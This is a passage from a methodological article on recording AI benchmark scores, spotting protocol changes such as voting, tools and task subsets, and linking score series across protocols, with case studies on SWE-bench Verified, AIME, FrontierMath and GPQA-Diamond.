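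Developers may also publish only their best results, and splitting runs cannot correct for scores that were never published. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the index limits this bias by including Epoch AI's own runs and independent leaderboards, which report results regardless of how well the model did. The source of each score is therefore worth recording, so that an analyst can leave out the developers' figures and see whether the trend changes.

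### What to store for every score

In October 2024 Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA-Diamond for a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI measured 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is 0.42 log-odds, or five months of progress at 1.0 log-odds a year. Epoch AI believes that differences in settings caused the gap but could not determine which ones, because organisations often do not report the prompts and temperatures they used to get such scores.

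Hariri and colleagues say a report on a reasoning system should describe the benchmark's structure, the sampling method, the rules for combining answers and for stopping, the quantity being estimated, and the method for calculating uncertainty. The record below combines that list with fields that curators already publish, using GPT-5's MathArena result as an example.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
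| Benchmark and questions used | CMIMC 2025, all 40 problems |
| Score and standard error | 90.0%, 2.4 points by MathArena's formula |
| Estimand | pass@1 |
| Model version | GPT-5; exact version unknown |
| Date run | August 2025 or later, after the contest |
| Samples | Four per problem |
| Combining rule | Average |
| Prompt and decoding | Final answer in a box; settings the developer recommends |
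| Effort setting | High |
| Token cap, and share of answers that hit it | Unknown |
| Tools | None |
| Scaffold | None |
| Retries | None; one submission per sample |
| Feedback | None |
| Grader | Parsing software and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a manual check if they disagree |
| Cost | $4.83 per run of a contest, averaged over four contests |
| Who ran it | MathArena's team |
| Source, and date read | Balunovic and colleagues, October 2026 |

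"Unknown" and "none" need separate entries, because an analyst could misread a blank token cap as "no cap". Recording a value as "unknown" also marks a gap that someone may be able to fill later, in this case from the model responses that MathArena publishes.

The model's name should identify its exact version. In one of Epoch AI's data tables, the identifier "gpt-5-nano-2025-08-07_high" includes the release date and the effort setting, so two settings of the same model don't get merged in a spreadsheet.

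The share of answers that reach the token cap shows whether the cap limited the score. In Hariri and colleagues' runs of gpt-oss-20b on 186 contest problems, 16% of the high-effort answers reached the cap of 81,920 tokens, while none of the low-effort answers did. The high-effort score might therefore have been higher with a larger cap. Curators with the resources could also store scores at several budgets, as McFadyen and colleagues advise.

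The field for retries should cover only new attempts at a question. Artificial Analysis repeats a request up to 30 times when the connection to a model fails, but this doesn't give the model a second chance at a question it got wrong. Failures that persist need their own note because curators differ in how they treat them. Artificial Analysis withholds the affected results. ARC Prize marks unfinished tasks as incorrect, and if it can't complete a test at some effort level, it leaves that level out and explains why.

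Changes in grading can also move scores, even when the model's answers stay the same. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for Humanity's Last Exam. A month later it raised the time limit for grading SciCode, a test of scientific programming, from 60 to 300 seconds, so that slow but correct programs would no longer fail.

For cost, Hariri and colleagues count everything the procedure uses:

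total cost = cost of generating answers + cost of evaluating them

The second term includes calls to a verifier and the work of deciding when to stop and which answer to submit. Answers that the procedure discards count toward the first term. Storing tokens as well as dollars lets a curator recalculate the cost when prices change. It also helps to record which prices were used, because ARC Prize uses public retail rates, while Artificial Analysis adjusts for the discount on text that a host has recently processed.

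The date the curator read a score matters because published values can change. Epoch AI refits its whole index when new data arrive, so a model's value can shift slightly even if none of its own scores have changed. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method that had affected its measurements. Second-hand descriptions can also become outdated. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* gives around eight runs per task, while METR's own page now gives six.

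Recording who ran each evaluation matters most in a series that accepts results from anyone. Most entries on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* are self-reported scores on public questions, which a submitter could have tuned a system to answer. ARC Prize keeps them separate from its verified results, which come from questions it does not publish.

Besides these fields, the most useful thing to keep is the answers themselves, because a curator can use them to rescore old models whenever the combining rule or the grader changes. Hariri and colleagues recommend also storing any verifier scores, the stopping and selection decisions, and an identifier for the random numbers used for each answer.

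Those details help someone reproduce a run exactly, but a score series usually only needs a second run to give a statistically compatible score. Hariri and colleagues warn that fixing the random seed doesn't test for this, because repeating the same random choices doesn't show how much the score would vary with different ones.

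## Checking published scores for protocol changes

Most published scores come with far less detail than the MathArena record for GPT-5. Anyone comparing two of them usually has to reconstruct the protocols from footnotes, then judge how much of the score gap the protocol differences could explain.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Find the methodology note for each score. It may be a footnote to the chart, an appendix to the announcement, or part of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks.
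2. Fill in the same record for both scores and list the fields that differ. An unknown field counts as a possible difference.
3. Sort the differences into those that alter the estimand (the quantity the score estimates) and those that alter only its precision. A difference alters the estimand if the two scores would still be expected to differ after unlimited repeats of both procedures on the same model.
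4. Work out which way each difference pushes the score and, where possible, by how much.

Second-hand accounts are a poor substitute for the note in step 1. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, a newsletter article, compares three scores on GPQA-Diamond: 84.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 84.6% for Grok 3 and 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort. It says Claude's score came from a majority vote over parallel lines of reasoning. But according to *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*, a forum post about the system card, Anthropic generated 256 answers and used a learned scoring model to pick one (best-of-n). Grok 3's score came from a vote over 64 answers, and the article mentions neither voting nor best-of-n for o3-mini. The three scores may therefore measure three different quantities.

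The table gives the usual result of steps 3 and 4 for the most common changes.

| Change | Alters | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging more runs | Precision only | None |
| Vote or best-of-n instead of one answer | Estimand | Up |
| Fewer votes | Estimand | Slightly down |
| Reasoning on, or higher effort | Estimand | Up on average |
| Tools added | Estimand | Up |
| Leaving out tasks that fail to run | Estimand (different questions) | Up, if they would have counted as failures |
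| New scaffold | Estimand | Either |

Changes in the number of runs averaged are the easiest to dismiss. Anthropic has switched between 5 and 10 runs for its GPQA-Diamond scores. If its models vary as much as those Lambert measured, the standard error would only fall from about 0.7 points with 5 runs to about 0.5 with 10.

The best way to measure the effect of a protocol change is to compare the same model's scores under both protocols, which Google published for its MMLU comparison. Switching from five worked examples to CoT@32 raised GPT-4's score by 0.08 log-odds and Gemini Ultra's by 0.57, which moved Gemini Ultra ahead of GPT-4.

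When an evaluator has left out m of a benchmark's N tasks, arithmetic gives a limit without any new runs. If s is the score on the remaining tasks, then

s × (N − m)/N ≤ score on all tasks ≤ s × (N − m)/N + m/N

The lower limit treats every omitted task as a failure and the upper limit treats every one as a success.

### SWE-bench Verified: Anthropic's scores

Anthropic has changed some part of its SWE-bench Verified protocol in nearly every release since Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

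| Model | Tasks | Tools | Reasoning | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 489 | Command line, file editing, planning | Unclear | Unknown |
| Claude 4 (May 2025) | 500 | Command line, file editing | Off | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 500 | Apparently the same | Apparently off | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | On | 25 |
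| Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 (April 2026) | Unknown | Unknown | Maximum effort | 5 |

Anthropic's announcement *Claude Opus 4.1* confirms that the Claude 4 models were tested on all 500 tasks and no longer used the planning tool.

The missing tasks matter little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 63.7% on 489 of the 500 tasks, according to the paper notes *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet*, so its score on all 500 must be between 62.3% and 64.5%. The lower limit matches the 62.3% that Brand and Denain list for the model, which suggests that their figure counts the 11 omitted tasks as failures. Three months later, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.7% on the full set. The gain on all 500 tasks was therefore between 8.2 and 10.4 points, compared with the 9.0-point difference between the published scores.

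Removing the planning tool probably lowered scores, if it had any effect. Measuring the effect would require scores from the same model with and without the tool.

Selecting among attempts made a much larger difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's other headline score, 70.3%, came from generating many solutions, discarding those that failed the visible regression tests, and submitting the one a scoring model ranked highest. This procedure added 6.6 points on the same 489 tasks.

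Anthropic kept publishing scores from parallel attempts. Verdent's *Claude Sonnet 5*, a coding-tool vendor's compilation, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 77.2% with one attempt per task and 82.0% with parallel attempts. If a series of Anthropic's record scores had included the 82.0% in September 2025, neither Opus 4.5 (80.9%) nor Opus 4.6 (81.42%) would have set a new record, although the scores without parallel attempts rose by 4.2 points over those releases. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues* (2026), which tracks nine of Anthropic's results, leaves out the parallel scores for this reason.

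The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is the hardest to read. The published gain is 0.52 points, and Keenable adds that Anthropic had modified the prompt for the newer score. Anthropic also turned reasoning on and averaged 25 runs instead of five. Going through the changes one at a time:

- The number of runs affects only precision. For a model that scores 81% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation of a single run is at most 1.75 points, so the standard error is at most 0.8 points with five runs and 0.35 with 25.
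- Turning reasoning on would normally raise the score.
- The modified prompt probably raised it too, since a developer has little reason to publish a prompt that does worse.

The 0.52-point difference is smaller than the noise could be, and both changes to the estimand push scores upward. A reader can't tell from these scores whether Opus 4.6 was better than Opus 4.5 at fixing bugs under equal conditions. The series had also come close to the limit of what the benchmark could measure, as OpenAI argued in the same month.

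### SWE-bench Verified: OpenAI, Epoch AI and the end of the benchmark

OpenAI was more consistent. From o3-mini until it stopped reporting the benchmark, it used a subset of 477 tasks, and for o3-mini it averaged four single-attempt runs. A chart of only OpenAI's models is therefore fairly safe on these two fields, but a chart that also includes Anthropic's models is less safe. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the 477 tasks, which puts its score on all 500 between 71.5% and 76.1%.

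That range is wide because the formula allows for the worst case. Epoch AI, which leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its infrastructure, checked the actual effect on published results for GPT-5 mini, which scored 59.9% on all 500 tasks and 59.8% without those 16. The worst case was 3.2 points, but at least one model had solved 11 of the 16, so the omitted tasks were not unusually hard. OpenAI left out 23 tasks, and nothing suggests that they were very different. Using these subsets seems to matter little for most comparisons, but it does matter when scores differ by only a point or two.

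Epoch AI's own series has a much larger break at its scaffold upgrade of February 2026, which also changed the environments and the token limits. The changelog records that performance improved "significantly" but gives no figure. The default chart now omits results from before the upgrade, which prevents a false break but shortens the series. The only figures available are second-hand. gu-log's *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026), a personal blog post about Epoch AI's announcement, lists GPT-5.1 at 68% with Epoch AI's scaffold and 76.3% in OpenAI's own report. This gap is between two organisations' results, so it does not measure how much the upgrade changed Epoch AI's scores.

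Smaller entries in the same changelog need careful reading. The day after the upgrade, Epoch AI gave OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.1 new versions of two tools. It did not expect existing scores to change, because the new versions did not apply to models it had already tested. Those scores are unaffected, but the newer models now run with different tools, which could slightly distort comparisons between old and new models.

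On 23 February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reporting the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. It noted that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. (Those two scores are GPT-5's on 477 tasks and Opus 4.5's on 500, so the gain on equal terms was somewhere between 5 and 9 points.)

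To find out, OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function name that the task description never mentions.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.
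- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

If none of those 82 tasks could be solved fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%. Vals AI, which has archived the benchmark because it is saturated, lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% as of 1 September 2026, with the public mini-SWE-agent scaffold. That is 485 of 500 tasks, so it must have solved at least 67 of the 82 faulty ones.

Several explanations are possible. The benchmark's developers have repaired some tasks over time, and the reviewers may have overestimated how hard others were. But OpenAI also found direct evidence that models had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required but that was introduced in a later version of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash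 about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description.

The four-step procedure would not catch this problem, because every field in the record can stay the same while newer models' training data contains more of the answers. The line on the chart will then rise even if evaluators run the test exactly as before. OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, but later estimated in *Separating signal from noise* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

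### AIME

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it gave results for three models with one answer and with a vote over 64.

| Model | AIME 2024, one answer | AIME 2024, vote | GPQA-Diamond, one answer | GPQA-Diamond, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

These figures, from an appendix to OpenAI's announcement, show how much voting raised each model's score. The gains on AIME were 4.1, 12.1 and 8.9 points. On GPQA-Diamond, the two weaker models gained about five points each and o1 gained less than one. As a result, o1 leads o1-preview by four points on GPQA-Diamond when scored on one answer but trails it by 0.3 points with voting.

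OpenAI then changed the protocol twice. For o3 it took a vote over 8 answers instead of 64, again without tools. By GPT-5 it had apparently dropped the vote and given the model tools, and a footnote warned against directly comparing results with and without tools. The contest also has new questions every year.

Changing from 64 votes to 8 lowers the expected score, if it has any effect. A vote over 8 answers will usually score between a single answer and a vote over 64, so for o1 the loss would be between zero and 8.9 points, and probably near the low end because voting gains level off early. GPT-5's protocol drops the vote, which lowers the score, and adds tools, which raise it. The net effect is unknown without a model that OpenAI ran under both protocols. Either effect is also harder to see near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to move.

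xAI drew criticism for a chart that mixed these protocols. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), published on 19 February, the company reported 93.3% for Grok 3 on AIME 2025, a contest that had come out a week earlier. The text stated that the score came from "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", in other words a vote over 64 answers. According to Inside Telecom's *xAI’s Grok 3 Sparks Debate Over AI Benchmarks*, OpenAI objected that the chart left out the equivalent score for its o3-mini-high model.

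To compare the two models fairly, readers of the chart needed either Grok 3's score with one answer or o3-mini-high's score with voting. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 77.3% without voting. Voting therefore added 16 points, nearly twice what it added to o1's score on the previous year's contest.

OpenAI's chart for o1 also showed gains from voting, but its appendix gives scores with and without voting for every model in the comparison. xAI disclosed its protocol in the text, which many announcements don't do, but readers need to know the protocol for both models to interpret the gap between them.

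### FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved 25% of FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, tested the released o3 the following April and measured about 10%, according to Dataconomy's *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25 percent, independent test says try 10* (2025). Two smaller OpenAI models, o4-mini and o3-mini-high, scored higher than o3 in Epoch AI's test. Crouse, in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports a score of 15% to 19% for o4-mini.

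o3-mini had already shown the same kind of gap. OpenAI claimed that the model, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved more than 32% of the problems on the first attempt, and Epoch AI measured 11%. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online post, quotes Epoch AI's possible reasons. OpenAI may have used a stronger internal scaffold or more computation per problem, or the gap may have arisen because Epoch AI tested on the full set of problems. Epoch AI added that it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods.

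Each reason corresponds to a field in the record (scaffold, token budget, questions), and OpenAI's announcement did not settle any of them. OpenAI said that o3-mini solved more than 28% of the hardest tier, nearly the same as its overall rate. Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two. A larger share of easy problems in OpenAI's set would therefore have raised the model's overall score but not its score on the hardest tier. So the choice of problems is unlikely to be the whole explanation, unless the hard problems in OpenAI's set were also easier than the rest of their tier.

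Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the 15-point gap between o3's two scores comes from each of the differences in scaffold, budget and problems. A chart that plotted the 25% score in December 2024, followed by Epoch AI's scores for later models, would show a sharp peak and then a fall.

The token limit and the question set also matter to anyone extending the series. Epoch AI's current protocol sets a limit of one million tokens, but a model that reaches 660,000 has to submit its answer in the next message, so it has about a third fewer tokens to work with than the stated limit. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12 of the 350 problems, according to the changelog of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Both of o3's scores come from the old version, so comparing either with a score on the new version combines the effect of the changed questions with the effects of any other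 differences.

FrontierMath also shows the value of recording who funded a test and who can see its questions. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch AI acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of the sponsorship. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but a score from a company with access to them needs independent confirmation more than most.

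### GPQA-Diamond: a case where the scores agree

Developers' scores sometimes agree with independent ones. Epoch AI took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own GPQA-Diamond result with the published score.

| Model | Published | Epoch AI | Standard error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | 2.2 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | 3.2 | +1.7 |
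| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | 3.2 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | 2.8 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | 2.6 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | 2.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | 2.7 | −2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI divided the gap by the standard error of its own score. No gap was larger than one standard error, and the lowest p-value was 0.32, well above the usual 0.05 threshold. Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is rare and found no sign that developers had inflated their GPQA scores by voting.

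The result is reassuring about large distortions but much less so about small ones. With standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, a gap must exceed 3.9 to 6.3 points to be significant. o1 gained only 0.7 points on this benchmark from a vote over 64 answers, so the test would easily miss an undisclosed vote by an equally strong model.

A stricter test would compare each gap with only the variation between runs, since both scores use the same questions. If the models varied as much between runs as Lambert's did and the developer's score came from a single run, the largest gap (2.8 points) would be about 1.8 standard deviations, which is still not statistically significant.

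Mistral's score came from an outside evaluator whose result the company endorsed. Of the other seven published scores, six are higher than Epoch AI's, and the seven average 1.1 points higher. That gap could be chance, or a small advantage from developers knowing their own models' best settings. Either way, it is too small to distort a trend over several years.

The comparison also covers only one model per developer. Anthropic's is Opus 4.1, so the comparison leaves out the 10-point gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is more than three standard errors. Other comparisons have reused that model's published score of 65%. xAI listed it next to Grok 3's scores in February 2025, four months after Anthropic published it, without noting the prompt or temperature used to get it.

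### Large, trivial and unknown effects

Putting the measured changes on the log-odds scale makes them comparable across benchmarks.

| Change | Model and benchmark | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 tasks left out | GPT-5 mini, SWE-bench Verified | −0.1 | less than 0.01 |
| Vote over 64 | o1, GPQA-Diamond | +0.7 | 0.04 |
| CoT@32 | GPT-4, MMLU | +0.9 | 0.08 |
| Parallel attempts with selection | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, SWE-bench Verified | +6.6 | 0.30 |
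| Vote over 64 | o1, AIME 2024 | +8.9 | 0.54 |
| CoT@32 | Gemini Ultra, MMLU | +6.3 | 0.57 |
| Vote over 64 | Grok 3, AIME 2025 | +16.0 | 1.41 |

Voting over 64 answers accounts for both the largest score change in the table and one of the smallest, so a reader can't assume that any type of protocol change is harmless, except a change in the number of runs averaged.

The table omits several important changes because nobody has published the data needed to estimate their effects. These include OpenAI's move from voting to tools on AIME, Anthropic's decision to turn reasoning on for SWE-bench Verified, and the separate causes of o3's gap on FrontierMath. In the first two cases, the developer changed several protocol fields in one release, and nobody has published an older model's score under the new protocol. The table also omits Epoch AI's scaffold upgrade for now, but Epoch AI re-ran key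 models, so anyone with the old and new scores for those models could calculate the effect directly.

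## Putting scores from different protocols on one scale

The most reliable way to join two parts of a score series is to re-run key models after the protocol changes, as Epoch AI did after its scaffold upgrade. If a re-run is impossible or too expensive, curators can use one of five other methods. The table lists all six, roughly in order of reliability.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
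|---|---|---|
| Re-run old models | Access to the old models | Many have been withdrawn |
| Link factor | A few models run under both protocols | The factor differs between models |
| Rescore stored answers | The original answers to each question | Covers only some protocol changes |
| Regression | Many scores, with both protocols in use at the same time | Can mistake progress for a protocol effect |
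| Item response model | Many models with scores on overlapping benchmarks | Depends on modelling assumptions |
| Split the series | The date of the change | No comparison across the break |

### Re-running old models

The curator reruns the old models on the same questions under the new protocol and replaces their old scores, so that every score in the series comes from one protocol. Repeating one of the original runs first helps, because a company may have changed a hosted model since the first test.

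In January, METR (2026) re-ran models after expanding its time horizon tests from 170 to 228 tasks and moving from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It reports the old and new estimates for seven models.

| Model | Old estimate (minutes) | New estimate (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
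| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimates for the two oldest models fell and the rest rose, so the trend became steeper. The time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR attributes the changes mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

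METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been so far behind the leading models that they would hardly have affected the trend. Re-running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the scaffold, so their scores still would not have come from the same protocol as those of the newer models. The oldest models in a series are usually the hardest to re-run, and they also have the most influence on the long-run slope.

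### Link factors

A link factor lets a curator convert old scores after running only a few models, called anchors, under both protocols:

link factor = log-odds(score under new protocol) − log-odds(score under old protocol)

The curator adds the factor to the log-odds of each old score and converts the result back to a percentage. This keeps the result below 100%, whereas adding 11 points for voting directly to a score of 95% would give 106%.

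Suppose a series is moving from single answers to voting, and Model A is the only anchor. Its score rises from 59% to 70%, so the link factor is 0.48 in log-odds. Model C, another invented model, has a 98% chance of answering each of nine questions correctly and a 10% chance on the tenth, so it scores 89.2% with single answers. Adding 0.48 to its log-odds predicts a voting score of 93%, but it actually scores 90%, because a large vote gets the nine easy questions right and the hard one wrong.

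The error of three points, or 0.40 log-odds, equals nearly five months of progress at 1.0 log-odds a year. Voting mostly helps on questions of medium difficulty. Model A has three of those and Model C has none, so Model C, the stronger model, has much less to gain.

Anchors of different strengths can correct for this. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, uses a link with a slope as well as a shift. In log-odds, it is

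new = α + β × old

If β is 1, α is an ordinary link factor. If β is below 1, strong models gain less than weak ones. Suppose the curator also has voting scores for Model B and a stronger Model D. Voting raises Model B from 71% to 80% and Model D from 88.4% to 90%. Model D's chance of a right answer is 0.98 on eight questions, 0.9 on one and 0.1 on one. The table gives the predictions for Model C.

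| Anchors | Link | Predicted vote | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Factor of 0.48 | 93.1% | +3.1 points |
| A and B | Line | 93.2% | +3.2 |
| A, B and D | Average factor of 0.38 | 92.4% | +2.4 |
| A, B and D | Line (α = 0.61, β = 0.79) | 90.7% | +0.7 |

Adding Model B does not help, because A and B are both much weaker than C and gain about the same from voting. Adding Model D helps because it is about as strong as C. Adaptive tests, which choose questions to suit each model, also need reference models close in strength to the model being tested. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that its reference questions place a model poorly if the model's strength is outside the range of the models used to calibrate them.

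OpenAI's scores for its first reasoning models provide a test of the link on real data. On AIME 2024, a vote over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score by 0.41 log-odds and o1-preview's by 0.49. Applying the average gain to o1 predicts a voting score of 82.0%, close to the actual 83.3%. On GPQA-Diamond, with the same models and protocol change, the gains were 0.22 and 0.27, which predicts 81.3% for o1, more than three points above its actual score of 78.0%.

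A change in token budget can cause an error in the opposite direction. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually do better than older ones at large budgets, so a link factor measured only on older models may raise a newer model's small-budget score by too little.

METR's results show why a slope can matter. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the seven changes in its table amount to a fall of about 4%. A curator who used that average as a link factor would have missed that the trend had become steeper. Costa fitted a line to seven models with estimates from both versions and found a slope of 1.21, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.02 to 1.39. Each doubling of the old estimate therefore corresponded to about 1.2 doublings of the new one.

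Costa also compared six models on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor with different questions and more answer options. The slope relating the two sets of scores was 0.98 in log-odds, close to a constant shift, but 1.31 in raw percentages. This supports using log-odds, but the two tests differ so much that Costa treats the comparison as a stress test rather than a valid conversion.

Few series have enough anchors to measure a slope well. Costa calculates that with six or seven models, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting that the slope differs from 1 only if the difference is at least about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference would take 23 to 31 models with the same spread and noise. Choosing anchors from the whole range of scores reduces the number needed. A 10% error is large enough to matter. If the true slope is 0.9 and the curator assumes 1, the linked score of a model 2 log-odds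 stronger than the average anchor will be 0.2 log-odds too high.

### How sampling error carries through

Random error in the anchors' scores carries over to every score adjusted with the link factor. By MathArena's formula, Model A's 59% has a standard error of 3.5 points for one run on 198 questions. Dividing by s(1 − s), where s is the score, converts this to 0.14 log-odds. The error of the 70% voting score is 0.16 log-odds. If the two errors were independent, the link factor would be 0.48 ± 0.21, and 0.21 log-odds is about two and a half months of progress.

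The actual error is smaller, because both protocols use the same questions and an unusually easy set would raise both scores. If the 198 questions have the same mix of difficulty as Model A's original ten, a single-answer score varies by about 2.4 points between runs, or 0.10 log-odds, and the score from a large vote hardly varies. Averaging 16 single-answer runs reduces the link factor's error to about 0.025 log-odds.

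Adding more old models to the series does not reduce this error, because the curator adjusts all of them by the same factor. Overestimating the factor raises the whole older part of the line and makes progress at the join look too small. Errors also accumulate across joins. With four joins and an independent error of 0.10 at each, the oldest scores have an error of 0.20 relative to the newest.

### Price indices and test equating

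Statistical offices have a similar problem when they update the basket of goods behind a consumer price index. They usually price both baskets in an overlap period and rescale one index to match the other, which is called chain-linking. If the old index stands at 120 when the new one starts at 100, the office multiplies all later values of the new index by 1.2. An error at one link stays in every later value.

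Running anchors under both protocols creates a similar overlap. But a price index needs only one ratio per link, while a benchmark link has to work for models of very different strengths, which may respond differently to the new protocol.

When exam boards publish a new version of a test, they convert its marks so that candidates who sat different versions can compete for the same places. This is called test equating. Costa cites the standard textbook on it, Kolen and Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*. The simplest method, mean equating, adds a constant, as a link factor does. Linear equating also adjusts the spread of the marks, as a link with a slope does. Equipercentile equating matches marks with the same percentile rank, so the conversion can follow a curve.

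Equating needs something that both versions share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) explains that this can be a set of common questions or a group of people who take both versions. Its own procedure uses AI models instead of people. Models suit this role well because they don't get tired or remember the first test. The difficulty is that a benchmark curator may have only ten models, while an exam board may have thousands of candidates.

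Equating also assumes that both versions test the same ability. Switching from single answers to voting arguably meets this condition, but letting a model use Python on a maths contest may not, since the new score also depends on how well the model writes programs. A curator can still calculate a link factor for such a change, but it will probably vary more between models.

### Rescoring stored answers

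If the curator kept the models' original answers, rescoring them can correct for some protocol changes without new runs, and as well as a re-run would. Rescoring ranks third here because few curators have stored answers for the models they need, and because it can't correct for many protocol changes.

The number of right answers among n samples is enough to estimate pass@1, and pass@k for any k up to n.

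Computing a majority-vote score requires the sampled answers themselves, not just the number that were right. If a model gets a question right in three of eight samples, the right answer loses the vote five to three when the wrong answers are all the same, but wins three to one when they are all different.

With 64 stored answers to each question, the curator can estimate the score from a vote over eight by drawing many groups of eight and averaging the results. The curator can also use runs with a large token cap to estimate the score at a smaller cap, as in McFadyen and colleagues' budget curves. Estimating the score for a larger vote or a larger cap requires new runs, and so does any change of prompt, effort setting, tools or scaffold.

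Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that a rigorous science of AI evaluation requires data on individual questions, not just final scores. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a shared format and a community repository for such results. With these data, an outside analyst can recompute scores that a developer reported in only one form.

### Regression with a protocol term

When the curator has only final scores, but many of them, a regression can estimate progress and protocol effects together:

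log-odds(score) = a + b × date + d × protocol + error

The protocol variable is 1 for a voting score and 0 for a single answer. The coefficient b estimates progress per year, and d estimates the average effect of voting. A series with several protocols needs one such variable for each change in protocol. Epoch AI similarly groups models by type, estimating separate trends of 14 points a year on its index for reasoning models and 6 for others.

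The regression works well only when evaluators use both protocols over the same period. The earlier table of six invented models has one column with voting only in months 6 and 18, and another with voting from month 18 onward. The regression recovers the true figures from both columns, 1.0 log-odds a year for the trend and 0.48 for voting, because the invented models improve at a perfectly steady rate. If each score instead strayed from the trend by about 0.1 log-odds, the standard error of the voting effect would be 0.09 in the first column and 0.17 in the second.

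With a single protocol switch, the regression also relies on steady progress. If an unusually good model arrived at the same time as the switch, the estimated protocol effect would include part of the model's improvement.

The regression is also biased if developers publish voting scores mainly when voting helps, because it then estimates the effect of voting from those models and overstates it for the rest.

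A term for cost can replace the protocol variable when token budgets have changed gradually:

log-odds(score) = a + b × date + g × log₁₀(cost) + error

Here g is the gain from a tenfold increase in cost. If cost rises by the same factor every year, log cost is a straight line in time, and no regression can separate its effect from progress. Estimating g therefore requires models of a similar date that were run at different costs, ideally the same model at several effort settings. The formula also assumes that every model gains equally from extra spending, although newer models often gain more.

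### Item response models

Psychometricians developed item response models to estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions at the same time. The simplest is the Rasch model:

log-odds(right answer) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of solving a question with a difficulty of 0 and a 27% chance with a difficulty of 2. The fitting software estimates the abilities and difficulties that best explain the results. Test-takers can answer different sets of questions, as long as the sets overlap enough. More complex versions add a slope for each question, which measures how sharply it separates weak test-takers from strong ones, and a minimum chance of success to account for lucky guesses.

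A curator can treat a benchmark under two protocols as two tests with separate difficulties and slopes, linked by the models that took both. Separate slopes matter for voting because voting acts more like a steeper slope than an easier test. It raises Model A's chance of a right answer from 60% to almost 100% on medium questions but lowers it from 10% to almost zero on hard ones.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the original method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies the same idea to whole benchmarks:

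score of model m on benchmark b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

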